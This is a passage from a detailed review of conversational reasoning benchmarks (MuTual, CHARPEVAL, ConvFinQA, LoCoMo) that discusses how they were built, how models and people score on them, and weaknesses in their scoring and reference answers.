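Shuffling the turns lowered the comparing version's score by only 3.8 points. Order matters little for the painting, whose price is the same wherever the speakers mention it, but it does matter whether a student's money troubles came before or after the scholarship. A model whose answers hardly depend on order could get many MuTual items right and still misread conversations in which a later remark overrides an earlier one.

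### Later scores on MuTual

Other teams soon raised the best score to 87%, according to Microsoft Research Asia. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists 88.93% for a system called PathReasoner in May 2024 (*Multi-turn dialogue reasoning on MuTual*). PathReasoner builds on RoBERTa-Large, a bigger version of the RoBERTa that scored 71.3%. RoBERTa-Large alone scores 87.46% on the same list, so most of the improvement since 2020 came with the larger model and only 1.5 points with PathReasoner's additions. On MuTual-plus, PathReasoner scores 81.49%, according to Wizwand's *SOTA Multi-turn Dialogue Reasoning benchmarks and papers with code*.

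Neither entry lists which part of the data its score comes from. If these scores are comparable with the 2020 test scores, the chance-corrected gap has shrunk to about 0.07 on MuTual and 0.17 on MuTual-plus.

There appears to be no published MuTual score for any named language model from 2025 or 2026. A current model would probably match these results, since RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. As with DREAM, models may have memorised answers from the exam websites, but those sites do not contain the rewritten replies. A model could memorise those only if its training data included MuTual itself, which is available online.

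### Replies that must also agree with a text

*CHARPEVAL* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition. The model receives a short background text and a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The right reply must answer the user's last message and use only facts from the text. Because the model is given everything it needs, the benchmark tests its ability to combine evidence rather than its outside knowledge.

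CHARPEVAL grew out of *CHARP* (2024), in which the same researchers found that flaws in a popular training set of such dialogues may teach models to ignore the conversation. CHARPEVAL has 2,160 items, split into two halves that use the same conversations and texts and differ only in the user's last message.

In one item, the user first says they like to bake bread in their spare time, and later mentions cooking cake, stews and broths. The background text gives the ingredients of both cake and bread. In the easy half, the user asks what they need to start baking bread. In the hard half, the user asks what they need "to get started baking in my spare time", and the reader has to go back to the first turn to see that this means bread. Cake is a reasonable distractor, but it perhaps makes the question ambiguous, since people bake cakes too.

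Two professional annotators wrote five wrong replies for each item, each with a different flaw. The table shows how often two models preferred each kind of reply on the hard half. One model is large and trained to follow instructions, and the other is a small "base" model without that training.

| Reply | In the bread item | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | Llama 2 base, 7 billion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
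| Correct | Ingredients of bread | 48% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact from the text | Ingredients of cake | 33% | 61% |
| Fact missing from the text | Bread and water as a simple meal | 1% | 0% |
| Common fact about the right subject | Bread as a staple food | 8% | 9% |
| Common fact about another subject | Cake at weddings and birthdays | 6% | 7% |
| Common expression | "The best thing since sliced bread" | 4% | 13% |

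Ghaddar and colleagues tested 13 openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Without worked examples, the large Qwen model scored highest on the hard half, with 48.7%, followed by Llama 3.3 with 48.3%. The small Llama 2 base model scored 10.4%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. With three worked examples in the prompt, the highest score on either half was 51.7%. Instruction training made far more difference than size. It separated two Qwen models of the same size by 28 points, while the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored only about six points below the one with 72 billion.

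The large Qwen model chose a reply that used the supplied text 81% of the time, either the correct reply or one that used an irrelevant fact. It picked the correct one in about 59% of those cases, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two.

Ghaddar and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' inability to reason over separated pieces of text in the input. They also measured attention, the weights a transformer gives to earlier words, in four small models. The instruction-trained Llama 2 model gave almost no weight to the conversation or the background text, while the comparable Qwen model gave both considerably more and scored over 20 points higher. This fits their explanation, but attention weights alone cannot show that ignoring the conversation caused the errors.

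The models' difficulty does not seem to come mainly from connecting a question to a remark several turns back. In the easy half, the user simply says "bread", so the earlier conversation hardly matters. Yet without worked examples, the 13 models averaged only about a quarter of a point more on the easy half than on the hard half, and five of them did better on the hard half. The large Qwen model preferred the irrelevant fact in 32% of easy items, almost as often as in hard ones.

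### Preferring a reply and writing one

The scoring method may be part of the reason. The models in CHARPEVAL never saw the six replies side by side or stated a choice. Ghaddar and colleagues attached each reply to the prompt in turn and calculated the perplexity of the whole sequence, which measures how unpredictable the model finds the text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

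Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sequence, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The reply with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice.

They had good reasons for this, since models often favour option A whatever it contains and can use one option to eliminate another. In the bread item, the correct reply and two wrong ones begin with "Well", which could lead a model to rule out the other three.

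But perplexity also depends on wording and length. A reply that repeats phrases from the preceding text is easy to predict, whether or not it answers the user. Because perplexity is averaged over all tokens, a longer reply made of predictable words can get a lower perplexity than a shorter, better one. A model might give the sentence about cake a lower perplexity and still answer correctly about bread if asked. It is hard to believe that a model with 72 billion parameters so often cannot pick out the ingredients of bread when a user asks for them and the text lists them.

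Evidence from replies that models wrote is mixed. In *CHARP*, human raters found that about 60% of the replies in one comparison either repeated all of the background text, including the irrelevant fact, or gave only the irrelevant fact. Perplexity scoring therefore does not fully explain the error. But Ghaddar and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude out of CHARPEVAL partly because such models had already done quite well at writing replies to the same conversations.

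*CHARPEVAL* did not measure human performance either, on the grounds that each item has one correct reply by design. People can still disagree with the reply marked correct. On the background-knowledge items in *DialogBench* (2023), which GPT-4 generated, people scored 92% and the largest Llama 2 model 66%. Without a human score for CHARPEVAL, there is no way to tell how far the best model score, about 50%, is from a careful reader's. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and no results for newer ones appear to have been published.

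## Chains of questions about company accounts (ConvFinQA)

*ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains questions about the earnings reports of large American companies. They require professional knowledge, whereas the exam dialogues and the conversation about baking bread call on knowledge that most adults have. The questions form a conversation about a document, as in CoQA and QuAC. After asking how much a cost has risen, someone might ask "and what is that as a percentage?" The system has to work out what "that" is, decide which figure to divide it by, and do the division.

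The reports themselves are short. On average, the system receives about 24 sentences and a table with six rows.

### From single questions to conversations

Chen and colleagues built the conversations from an earlier benchmark, FinQA, rather than by recording analysts at work. For FinQA, finance experts wrote questions that take several steps to answer and set down the steps as a small program. Chen and colleagues split each program into single steps and made each step one turn of a conversation. When a step needed a new number from the report, they sometimes added a turn that asked only for that number. A "simple" conversation comes from one FinQA question, and a "hybrid" conversation joins two questions about the same report.

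This produced outlines without wording. Accountants, MBAs and others with finance backgrounds, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, then wrote the questions. They could skip turns that nobody would ask and discard outlines they could not make sound natural.

ConvFinQA contains 14,115 questions in 3,892 conversations, of which 2,715 are simple and 1,177 are hybrid. About 35% of the questions ask for a number stated in the report, another 35% require one calculation, and the rest require two or more. In a sample of 200 questions, over 60% relied on earlier questions. In 65% of the hybrid conversations sampled, the second half referred back to the first.

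ConvFinQA builds its questions by working backwards from a solution, so the earlier turns often lead the system through the steps one by one. A real analyst might give less help and ask straight away for the percentage change in some total.

### A conversation about staff shares

One published conversation concerns share-based compensation, which is pay that employees receive in the form of company shares. The table lists its cost for each year and the income tax benefit, the tax that the company saves as a result. There are five questions:

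| Question | From the table | From earlier turns | From finance | Program and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compensation cost in 2010 | 18.1 | Nothing | Nothing beyond the row's label | 18.1 |
| "and what was the income tax benefit?" | −6.3 | The year 2010 | Nothing beyond the row's label | −6.3 |
| The sum of both | 18.1 and −6.3 | Which figures "both" means | The saving offsets the cost | add(18.1, −6.3) = 11.8 |
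| "and what was that sum in 2009?" | 14.6 and −5.2 | Which two rows to add | The same | add(14.6, −5.2) = 9.4 |
| The change in the sum from 2009 to 2010 | All four figures | What the sum consists of | A change is the later figure minus the earlier one | add(18.1, −6.3), add(14.6, −5.2), subtract(#0, #1) = 2.4 |

In the last program, #0 and #1 stand for the results of the first and second steps. The program starts from the figures in the report instead of reusing the totals 11.8 and 9.4 from earlier turns, so the system has to keep track of how those totals were calculated.

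Little of this requires training in finance. An accountant would recognise 11.8 as the cost after tax, but a reader who has never heard of share-based compensation can still add the two numbers, because the table prints the minus sign.

Suppose the questioner went on to ask, "and what is that as a percentage?" The usual convention is to divide a change by the earlier year's figure:

$$\frac{11.8 - 9.4}{9.4} = \frac{2.4}{9.4} \approx 25.5\%$$

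Dividing by the 2010 figure would give 20.3%, and nothing in the table rules that out. The linking fact in this invented sixth question is the convention for which figure to divide by, which professionals seldom state to each other.

### Scoring the result and scoring the program

Chen and colleagues report two scores. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the program produces the right result when run. Program accuracy is the share for which it is equivalent to the reference program. The available operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, raising to a power, and checking whether one number is greater than another.

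Execution accuracy can count a wrong program as correct when its answer is right by luck. A comparison returns only yes or no, so a program that compares the wrong two figures can still be right about half the time. Program accuracy avoids that error, but it can also mark a valid program wrong because it uses different steps. For example, a reader could also find the change of 2.4 by subtracting one cost from the other and one benefit from the other, then adding the two differences.

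Researchers also differ over what counts as the same program. *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) requires the text to match exactly, so add(−6.3, 18.1) would fail if the reference were add(18.1, −6.3).

### Experts, crowd workers and the first models

The main model in the 2022 experiments was FinQANet, a system built for FinQA. It picks out the rows and sentences that seem relevant, then writes a program from them. FinQANet, T5 and GPT-2 were all trained on the training conversations. GPT-3, a much larger general language model, had only ten worked examples in its prompt, along with the correct evidence.

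| Who answered | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finance experts | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| FinQANet with the correct evidence | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| FinQANet | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| T5 | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| GPT-2 | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Crowd workers | 46.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-3, writing ordinary formulas | 45.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-3, giving only the answer | 24.1% | – |

Two experts and a group of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered the same sample of 200 questions. The experts scored 42.5 points higher than the workers, and FinQANet scored almost exactly halfway between the two groups. A guessed number is almost never right, so the guessing rate is close to zero. FinQANet's chance-corrected gap is about 0.23 with the experts as the human baseline and −0.47 with the crowd workers, so whether the model falls well short of humans or beats them depends on which group it is compared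 with.

Chen and colleagues take the low crowd score as evidence that the questions require a lot of expertise. Expertise surely explains part of the gap between the crowd workers and the experts, but the groups differed in other ways too. The workers earned $2 a question, while the experts' pay was in line with the question writers' average of roughly $60 an hour. The workers also have a program score, so they must have supplied their steps as well as their results, in a format that was probably new to them.

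The look-up questions are another reason for doubt. If the sample had the same mix of questions as the whole benchmark, and the workers had got every look-up right, they would have answered fewer than one in five calculations correctly. More likely they missed many look-ups too, which suggests they rushed or were confused about the task. The workers agreed on answers less than 60% of the time, compared with over 85% for the experts.

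The experts are the better baseline for a tool meant to help analysts, just as counsellors or maintenance practitioners are for questions about their own work. But this baseline consists of only two people and 200 questions, and the experts disagreed with about one in ten reference answers.

### Which turns and conversations were hardest

FinQANet and GPT-3 had almost opposite weaknesses. These are their execution accuracies, with GPT-3 writing formulas from one of three sets of worked examples:

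| Questions | FinQANet | GPT-3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 68.9% | 48.9% |
| Look up a number | 82.5% | 35.3% |
| Calculate something | 62.1% | 55.6% |
| Simple conversations | 72.4% | 52.2% |
| Hybrid conversations, first part | 68.1% | 56.3% |
| Hybrid conversations, second part | 52.4% | 22.9% |

GPT-3 did worse on questions that required no calculation than on those that did. When asked for "that value in the subsequent year", it often repeated the previous year's value. In one conversation about share prices, the questioner asked for a change since 2004 and then for the change between 2007 and 2008. GPT-3 answered the second question with the change from 2004 to 2009. It had trouble as early as the second turn of a conversation, which usually refers to the first. Failing to track references to earlier questions was clearly a large part of this model's problem.

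FinQANet usually resolved such references correctly when it only had to find a number, and it mostly detected changes of subject. Its accuracy tended to fall in later turns, where the program has to combine several earlier steps. Chen and colleagues observe that once it got one turn wrong, it rarely got the following ones right. It presumably repeated the same misreading, since it rebuilt each program from the report. It can't have been reusing its wrong answers, because its input included the earlier questions but not its answers to them.

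Some mistakes were unrelated to finance or to the conversation. One report gives a company's liability for interest and penalties as $77 million, $55 million and $48 million for 2018, 2017 and 2016 "respectively". The first question asks for the difference between 2017 and 2018. GPT-3 correctly chose subtraction but used the figures for 2016 and 2017, subtracting 48 from 55.

### Later models, with and without code

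Most later studies use the 421 development conversations because the test answers are not public, but their methods vary a good deal. *BloombergGPT* (2023) tested a model trained partly on financial documents and gave it the correct answers to all earlier questions, so that a mistake on one question could not affect the next. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested general models without giving them worked examples. Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, had GPT-4 write Python code for a computer to run, and collected earlier results for comparison. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, trained a small model for financial reasoning and compared it with larger ones.

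| Model | Runs code | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Codex, answer only | No | 40.0% | Khatuya and colleagues |
| BloombergGPT | No | 43.4% | Khatuya and colleagues |
| Codex, reasoning in words | No | 45.6% | Khatuya and colleagues |
| Codex, writing code | Yes | 64.6% | Khatuya and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | No | 59.9% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | No | 76.5% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4, writing code | Yes | 74.8% | Khatuya and colleagues |
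| GPT-4, writing code, with selected evidence and examples | Yes | 82.0% | Khatuya and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | No | 78.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 82.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Fin-R1 | No | 85.0% | Liu and colleagues |

Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, scored 5.6 points higher when it spelled out its reasoning in words than when it gave only the answer, and another 19 points higher when it wrote code. GPT-4 scored slightly lower with code than without, but the two scores come from different studies with different prompts, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4 did better with worked examples chosen to suit each question and a second model that first picked out the relevant facts.

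The last three scores are probably a little too high. An LLM marked the answers and was told to accept 1.98 where the reference was 2. Fin-R1 had also trained on 7,629 ConvFinQA questions, drawn from a pool the size of the whole benchmark, so some test questions may have been among them. DeepSeek-R1's score, about seven points below the experts' average, is more informative because DeepSeek-R1 is a general model.

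There appears to be no published ConvFinQA score for a leading model from late 2025 or 2026. Even studies from 2026 test older models. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, Shu, Liu and Xie (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024. Prompted directly, it answered 55.4% of questions correctly. A system that let it search repeatedly and run code reached 81.9%, and got every question right in 78.5% of conversations. This system had to find its evidence among 52,847 passages instead of receiving the right page, so its score does not belong in the table. The 55.4% is also surprisingly low given that GPT-4 scored 76.5% three years earlier, and probably reflects the set-up more than DeepSeek-V3's ability to read accounts. A current leading model would very likely do at least as well as DeepSeek-R1.

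### Wrong and ambiguous answers

As models' scores approach those of experts, errors in the reference answers matter more. There seems to be no audit of ConvFinQA itself, but its questions are based on FinQA, where Khatuya and colleagues reviewed 100 of their system's errors. In seven, the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, or the question was ambiguous. Since the system got about a quarter of the FinQA questions wrong, correcting such cases would add less than two percentage points to its score.

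The true share is probably higher, because some errors that Khatuya and colleagues attribute to the model are debatable. One question asks for the "variation" in a company's lease obligations between 2011 and 2012, which fell from $148 million to $124 million. The model answered −24 and the reference answer is 24. They count this as an error of logic, but many readers would accept either answer.

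Other financial questions have the same weakness. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, cites a question about a company's "total debt". The company reports short-term borrowings, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately, and the expected total depends on which of these the answer's writer included. An expert would know that several definitions exist but could not tell which one was meant. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) also corrected ambiguous, unsolvable and wrongly answered questions in public benchmarks on finance, including one derived from FinQA.

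### Finance, references or arithmetic

One of FinQANet's published errors shows why the causes of a mistake are hard to separate. After other questions about a company's cash flow from operations, the questioner asks for the decline from 2009 to 2010 as a percentage of the 2009 figure. The table gives $559.7 million for 2009 and $515.2 million for 2010, a decline of about 8%. A sentence below the table adds that the 2010 figure would have been $765.2 million without a change in accounting. FinQANet compared the two figures for 2010 and would have reported a drop of about 33%. It divided correctly, but it lost track of the years and missed the difference between a reported figure and an adjusted one, which an accountant would notice.

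**Arithmetic** is the easiest of the three to fix. Shu and colleagues counted 208 arithmetic errors on FinQA with a basic system and 25 with the one that runs code. Not all of those 208 were slips in calculation, though. In one of their examples, which they call an arithmetic error, the model correctly calculated the wrong formula, dividing total growth over two years by two instead of working out the compound annual rate. *FinanceReasoning* gives a cleaner result. DeepSeek-R1 worked out the method and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned it into code, which corrected 91.7% of DeepSeek-R1's calculation errors.

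**Lost references** explain much of GPT-3's score. The evidence for later models is indirect. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 76.5% on ConvFinQA but only 68.8% on FinQA, whose questions stand alone. Splitting a problem into turns seems to have helped GPT-4 more than the references between turns hurt it. References can still cause trouble when a system keeps notes. *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Llama model on both FinQA and ConvFinQA. Stored notes helped with single questions, but in conversations, searching the report again at each turn worked better, because a misreading saved in the notes can affect every later answer.

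A lack of finance knowledge often caused FinQANet's errors, according to Chen and colleagues. General models now have much more of this knowledge. In *RealFin* (2026), several scored 88% to 90% on questions adapted from chartered financial analyst exams, even with some of the conditions left out, and did better than models built for finance. Unfamiliar terms caused only 34 of the 266 errors that remained in Shu and colleagues' full system. Well over half came from picking the wrong figure or failing to combine figures from several tables, although searching thousands of passages makes such errors more likely.

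When recent models already have the right page, their main difficulty is working out which figures and which convention the question intends. Only nine of the 100 errors that Khatuya and colleagues reviewed came from missing facts, and 84 were errors of logic, a label that includes disputes over a minus sign or a percentage. Their system, which used Python for the arithmetic, scored 88.2% on ConvFinQA questions that rely on the table alone and 73.7% on those that rely on the text alone. A table labels each number with a row and a year, whereas in a sentence the reader has to work out what the number measures. Knowledge of finance helps with these choices, but some of the conventions are only habits of the people who wrote the answers.

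## Questions about months of conversation (LoCoMo)

A system answering ConvFinQA questions receives about a page of text. In LoCoMo, the text is a months-long chat between two friends. An answer may depend on a single remark among nearly 600 turns, which the system has to find before it can draw any inference from it.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues built LoCoMo (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024) because earlier research on long conversations covered no more than five sessions and about 1,000 tokens. LoCoMo's conversations average 27 sessions and 16,618 tokens. Besides question answering, the benchmark includes two other tasks, summarising the events in a speaker's life and continuing a chat that contains pictures.

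### Making the conversations

Maharana and colleagues had language models write the conversations and had people correct them. Collecting real private chats over many months would have been difficult both practically and legally.

LoCoMo's characters began as descriptions of four or five sentences from an older chat dataset. GPT-3.5 expanded each into a fuller profile, with details such as a job, a family and daily habits. Another OpenAI model then wrote a timeline of up to 25 dated events for each character, spread over six to twelve months. It first generated three unrelated events and then added others that followed from them. One character, Jack, wants to be a hotel manager. He enrols on a hotel management course in July and posts on social media three months later about how exciting it is.

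Two copies of GPT-3.5 then played the characters, one session at a time. After each session, the models wrote a summary and short notes on what each speaker had revealed. For the next session, each copy received the latest summary, the relevant notes, its character's profile and any events in that character's life since the last session. A character who got a dog in one session could therefore talk later about taking it to play with a neighbour's dog. The models could also share photos by writing a caption, turning it into search terms and taking a picture from the web.

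Finally, annotators edited nearly 15% of the turns and removed or replaced about 19% of the pictures. In one conversation, a speaker mentions a postcard from Paris that her grandmother sent her, but later says she got it from an antique shop. An annotator changed the later turn to say that her grandmother got it from the shop.

Maharana and colleagues accept that the dialogues may not capture all the nuances of real online conversation. The characters probably announce their news more fully than old friends usually do, because the models had a list of events to work into the chat.

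### Fifty conversations or ten

LoCoMo has two versions, which later papers often confuse. The February 2024 preprint describes 50 conversations, averaging 305 turns and 9,209 tokens. The version published that August describes ten, averaging 588 turns. In *Evaluation Benchmark Details* on GitHub, praeclarumjj3 (2024) pointed out that the first release contained the 50 conversations but no questions. Maharana replied that the team had since released questions and answers for a smaller set, made up of the longest conversations.

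Anyone who tests a system on the public questions is therefore almost certainly using the ten conversations. Yet *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, which would come to about 10,000 questions, while the public set has 1,986. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) also gives the number as 50 and describes them as conversations between humans. The project's web page, Snap Research's *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, still gives the preprint's averages, which may explain some of the confusion.

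The smaller number matters when comparing scores because about 200 questions concern each pair of friends. A system that keeps poor notes on one pair can get many related questions wrong.

### Five types of question

| Type | Questions | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---:|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | Information from one session |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Information from several sessions |
| Temporal | 321 | Working something out from dates and other clues about time |
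| Open-domain | 96 | Something a speaker said, plus commonsense or a fact about the world |
| Adversarial | 446 | Recognising that the conversation does not contain the answer |

"Multi-hop" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. A question that joins two turns from the same session counts as single-hop.

EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, part of the documentation for a testing tool, includes a temporal question about when a woman called Caroline went to an LGBTQ support group. In a chat dated 8 May 2023, she tells her friend Melanie that she went "yesterday", so the answer is 7 May 2023. The reasoning resembles that in DREAM's birthday question, but here the reader does not have to supply the date because it appears at the top of the session.

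"Open-domain" usually describes questions that a system may answer from any source it can find. In LoCoMo, it means questions that combine what a speaker said with outside knowledge. Suppose someone asked what subject Caroline might study. She has said that she is continuing her education and looking into careers, and that she is interested in counselling or mental-health work. The outside knowledge is that people who want to become counsellors often study psychology, so psychology is a good answer to this invented question, whether or not either friend mentions it. Social work would also be reasonable, so whoever marks the answers has to decide how much to accept, whereas the birthday question has only one possible answer.

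The paper and the data file also number the question types differently. Maharana and colleagues list temporal questions third, but EvalScope's example shows that the data file numbers them 2. A researcher who applies the paper's order to the file's numbers will mislabel the scores. Readers can check for this error by looking at the number of questions. The original has 96 open-domain questions, and *AMA* (2026) lists the same number. If a paper's "open-domain" score covers 321 or 841 questions, it belongs to another type.

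Most recent studies leave out the adversarial questions and score the other 1,540. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) explains that the adversarial questions are not part of the standard comparison, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* adds that most systems do not support them. Only 6% of the remaining questions are open-domain.

### Scores from 2024

Maharana and colleagues marked answers by token F1. These are their main results, multiplied by 100:

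| Type | People | GPT-4-turbo | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-3.5, 16K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-hop | 95.1 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 52.6 |
| Multi-hop | 85.8 | 51.5 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Temporal | 92.6 | 51.4 | 26.9 | 24.3 |
| Open-domain | 75.4 | 38.5 | 52.2 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial | 89.4 | 15.7 | 2.5 | 14.8 |
| All | 87.9 | 51.6 | 42.8 | 35.9 |

"16K" means that GPT-3.5's context window, the text it can take in at once, holds about 16,000 tokens. GPT-4-turbo had the best overall score, but Claude 3 Sonnet did better on open-domain questions. Guessing scores close to zero on those questions, so the chance-corrected gap was about 0.31 for Claude and 0.49 for GPT-4-turbo.

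The preprint has different open-domain scores, 24.6 for GPT-4-turbo and 37.2 for GPT-3.5 with the 16K window. For that version, Maharana and colleagues cut off the earlier part of each conversation before giving it to GPT-4-turbo. In the published version, the model received the whole conversation.

Longer context helped with most questions but hurt on adversarial ones. Llama 3, with a 4K-token context window, scored 80.0 on adversarial questions and 17.0 on single-hop ones. It presumably had too little of the chat to work from and often responded that it couldn't answer. Models with the full chat could usually find something that looked like an answer, and they were especially likely to attribute an event to the wrong speaker. If a question asked when Melanie went to the support group, such a model might give the date of Caroline's visit.

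Leaving out the adversarial questions therefore makes long-context models look better. GPT-4-turbo's average rises from 51.6 on all the questions to about 62 on the 1,540 that remain.

The human scores need some caution because Maharana and colleagues do not explain who answered the questions, how many they answered or whether they could search the text. The models' overall scores are averages weighted by the number of questions of each type, but the same calculation for people gives 91.1, not the reported 87.9. The human answers may have come from a sample with a different mix of questions.

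### Answers that cannot be copied

Of the five question types, people scored lowest on open-domain questions, at 75.4. This does not necessarily mean they found them hard, because token F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference.

To reduce this problem, Maharana and colleagues took the reference answers directly from the conversations as much as possible and told the models to reuse the exact wording. For most questions, the model and the person who wrote the reference can therefore draw on the same words. The answer to an open-domain question often isn't in the conversation, so each has to choose words independently.

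Token F1 can give more credit for a wrong date than for a reasonable subject that shares no words with the reference. In the invented question about Caroline's studies, the reference is "Psychology". The answer "A degree in psychology" has an F1 of 0.5, while "Counselling", which is just as sensible, scores 0. In the temporal question, the wrong answer "8 May 2023" scores 0.67 because it shares two of its three words with the correct answer, "7 May 2023".

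People lost 24.6 points on open-domain questions and only 4.9 on single-hop ones. Differences in wording probably explain much of that, and must have lowered the models' scores too. The 2024 scores don't show whether a model failed to make the inference or made it and worded the answer differently.

### Finding the right turns

Maharana and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with retrieval, a search step that picks turns from the conversation and hands them to the model. Because the benchmark records which turns contain the evidence for each question, they could measure recall, meaning how much of that evidence the search found:

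| Type | 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-hop | 68.0% | 77.7% | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| Multi-hop | 35.4% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 73.0% |
| Temporal | 70.4% | 77.3% | 83.5% | 89.6% |
| Open-domain | 33.1% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial | 43.9% | 54.7% | 66.3% | 72.5% |

Recall was lowest for open-domain questions at every setting. Recall for multi-hop questions was almost as low when the search returned only five turns, which makes sense because their evidence is scattered over several sessions, but it improved more when the search returned more turns. Recall for open-domain questions was probably low because the evidence does not resemble the question. The search looks for turns with a similar meaning, and a question about what Caroline might study is closer in meaning to a remark about classes or exams than to one about helping people with their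 mental health.

Retrieving fifty turns instead of five nearly doubled the evidence found, but F1 on open-domain questions fell slightly, from 25.0 to 22.4, while F1 on multi-hop questions rose from 31.2 to 40.6. Maharana and colleagues suggest that irrelevant turns can keep a model from using facts it learned in training, and report that retrieval made open-domain answers worse. Their evidence for this is weak, because the score without retrieval in that comparison is 29.5, while their main results for GPT-3.5 range from 20.4 to 25.9 depending on the context window. Compared with those results, retrieval made little difference.

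The form of the stored text also affected the score. When the search returned five of the short notes instead of five turns, the overall score rose from 38.8 to 43.3. With ten session summaries, the search found the right session 84.7% of the time, but the model scored only 32.0, probably because the summaries had left out the detail that the question was about.

### Scores from 2026

Most new LoCoMo results come from memory systems, programs that store a conversation and search it to answer questions. Among the 2026 systems, HyMem scores about 77% on the open-domain questions and EnSIMem scores 90.6% overall.

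HyMem's 77% can't be compared directly with the human score of 75.4. An LLM judge accepted 77% of HyMem's answers as correct, whereas the human score is an average F1, which gives partial credit for matching words. A person who answered every question sensibly could still have an F1 of 75. To compare people with these systems, researchers would have to give the human answers to the same judge, and nobody appears to have done so.

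With only 96 open-domain questions, chance has a large effect as well. The usual 95% margin for a score of 77% is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{96}} \approx 0.084$$

or about eight points either way, so the score is compatible with anything from about 69% to 85%. The formula treats the questions as independent. Since they come from just ten conversations, the real margin is probably wider.

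The overall score is a poor measure of how well a system answers open-domain questions, which make up 96 of the 1,540. A system that scores 90.6% gets about 145 questions wrong, and those could include all 96.

Scores are lower when one team tests several systems under the same conditions. *EvalMem* (2026), which presents a method for finding where memory systems fail, tested seven of them on all 1,986 questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the systems scored from 60.2% to 75.3% and averaged 68.1%. GPT-4.1 raised the average to 70.9% and the best score to 78.1%.

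Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, compared systems on the 314 non-adversarial questions about the last two conversations. Their own system, LazyMem, keeps every message as it is. When a question arrives, it retrieves up to 50 messages, adds their neighbours and has a language model condense whatever is relevant. Mem0, like most of the other systems, writes its notes before it knows the question. Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote the final answers, and a DeepSeek model judged them:

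| What Qwen3-32B received | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | Open-domain | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the turns marked as evidence | 86% | 67% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 20 retrieved messages | 81% | 49% | 51% | 75% | 67% |
| 50 retrieved messages | 81% | 48% | 46% | 65% | 66% |
| Notes by Mem0 | 57% | 42% | 15% | 60% | 45% |
| Messages condensed by LazyMem | 78% | 58% | 55% | 85% | 69% |

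LazyMem does best on open-domain questions, which were among the hardest in 2024. Newer models may be better at them, but the change from token F1 to a judge that accepts other wordings probably also raised scores. The evidence is limited because there were probably only 20 such questions. Every open-domain score in these experiments is a multiple of 5%, so 85% would mean 17 right answers.

Qwen3-32B also did worse on open-domain questions when given only the marked evidence than when given 20 retrieved messages. The difference may be only three answers, but if it is real, the marked evidence leaves out some helpful information. For example, to guess what Caroline might study, it helps to know about her job and plans, not just the one remark an annotator marked.

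Yu and colleagues' annotators traced the causes of 60 errors made by the smaller version of LazyMem. In 24 the search had missed evidence, in 12 the condensing step had lost or distorted it, and in the other 24 Qwen3-32B had enough evidence but still answered wrongly. *EvalMem* attributes a larger share of errors to search. With GPT-4o-mini, 22.1% of all questions involved a retrieval fault, 7.7% a fault in what the system had stored, and 6.5% a model that failed despite having the right evidence. Some questions had more than one fault. The 6.5% is about a fifth of the wrong answers, compared with two fifths in Yu and colleagues' count.

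In the *EvalMem* experiments, retrieving more records stopped helping after eight to ten, where accuracy peaked. Retrieving twenty instead of ten more than doubled the share of questions on which irrelevant material obscured the evidence. Adding neighbouring messages is more useful, because a remark in a chat often depends on the one before it. With the smaller LazyMem, adding two messages on either side of each retrieved one raised the share of questions with complete evidence from 78.1% to 88.9%, and accuracy from 63% to 68%.

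None of these studies tested a leading model from late 2026. There appears to be no published score for one that simply reads the whole conversation, although 16,618 tokens is a small fraction of what such models can take in. A current model would very likely do much better than GPT-4-turbo did in 2024, but how much better is hard to measure because some of the reference answers are wrong.

### Errors in the reference answers

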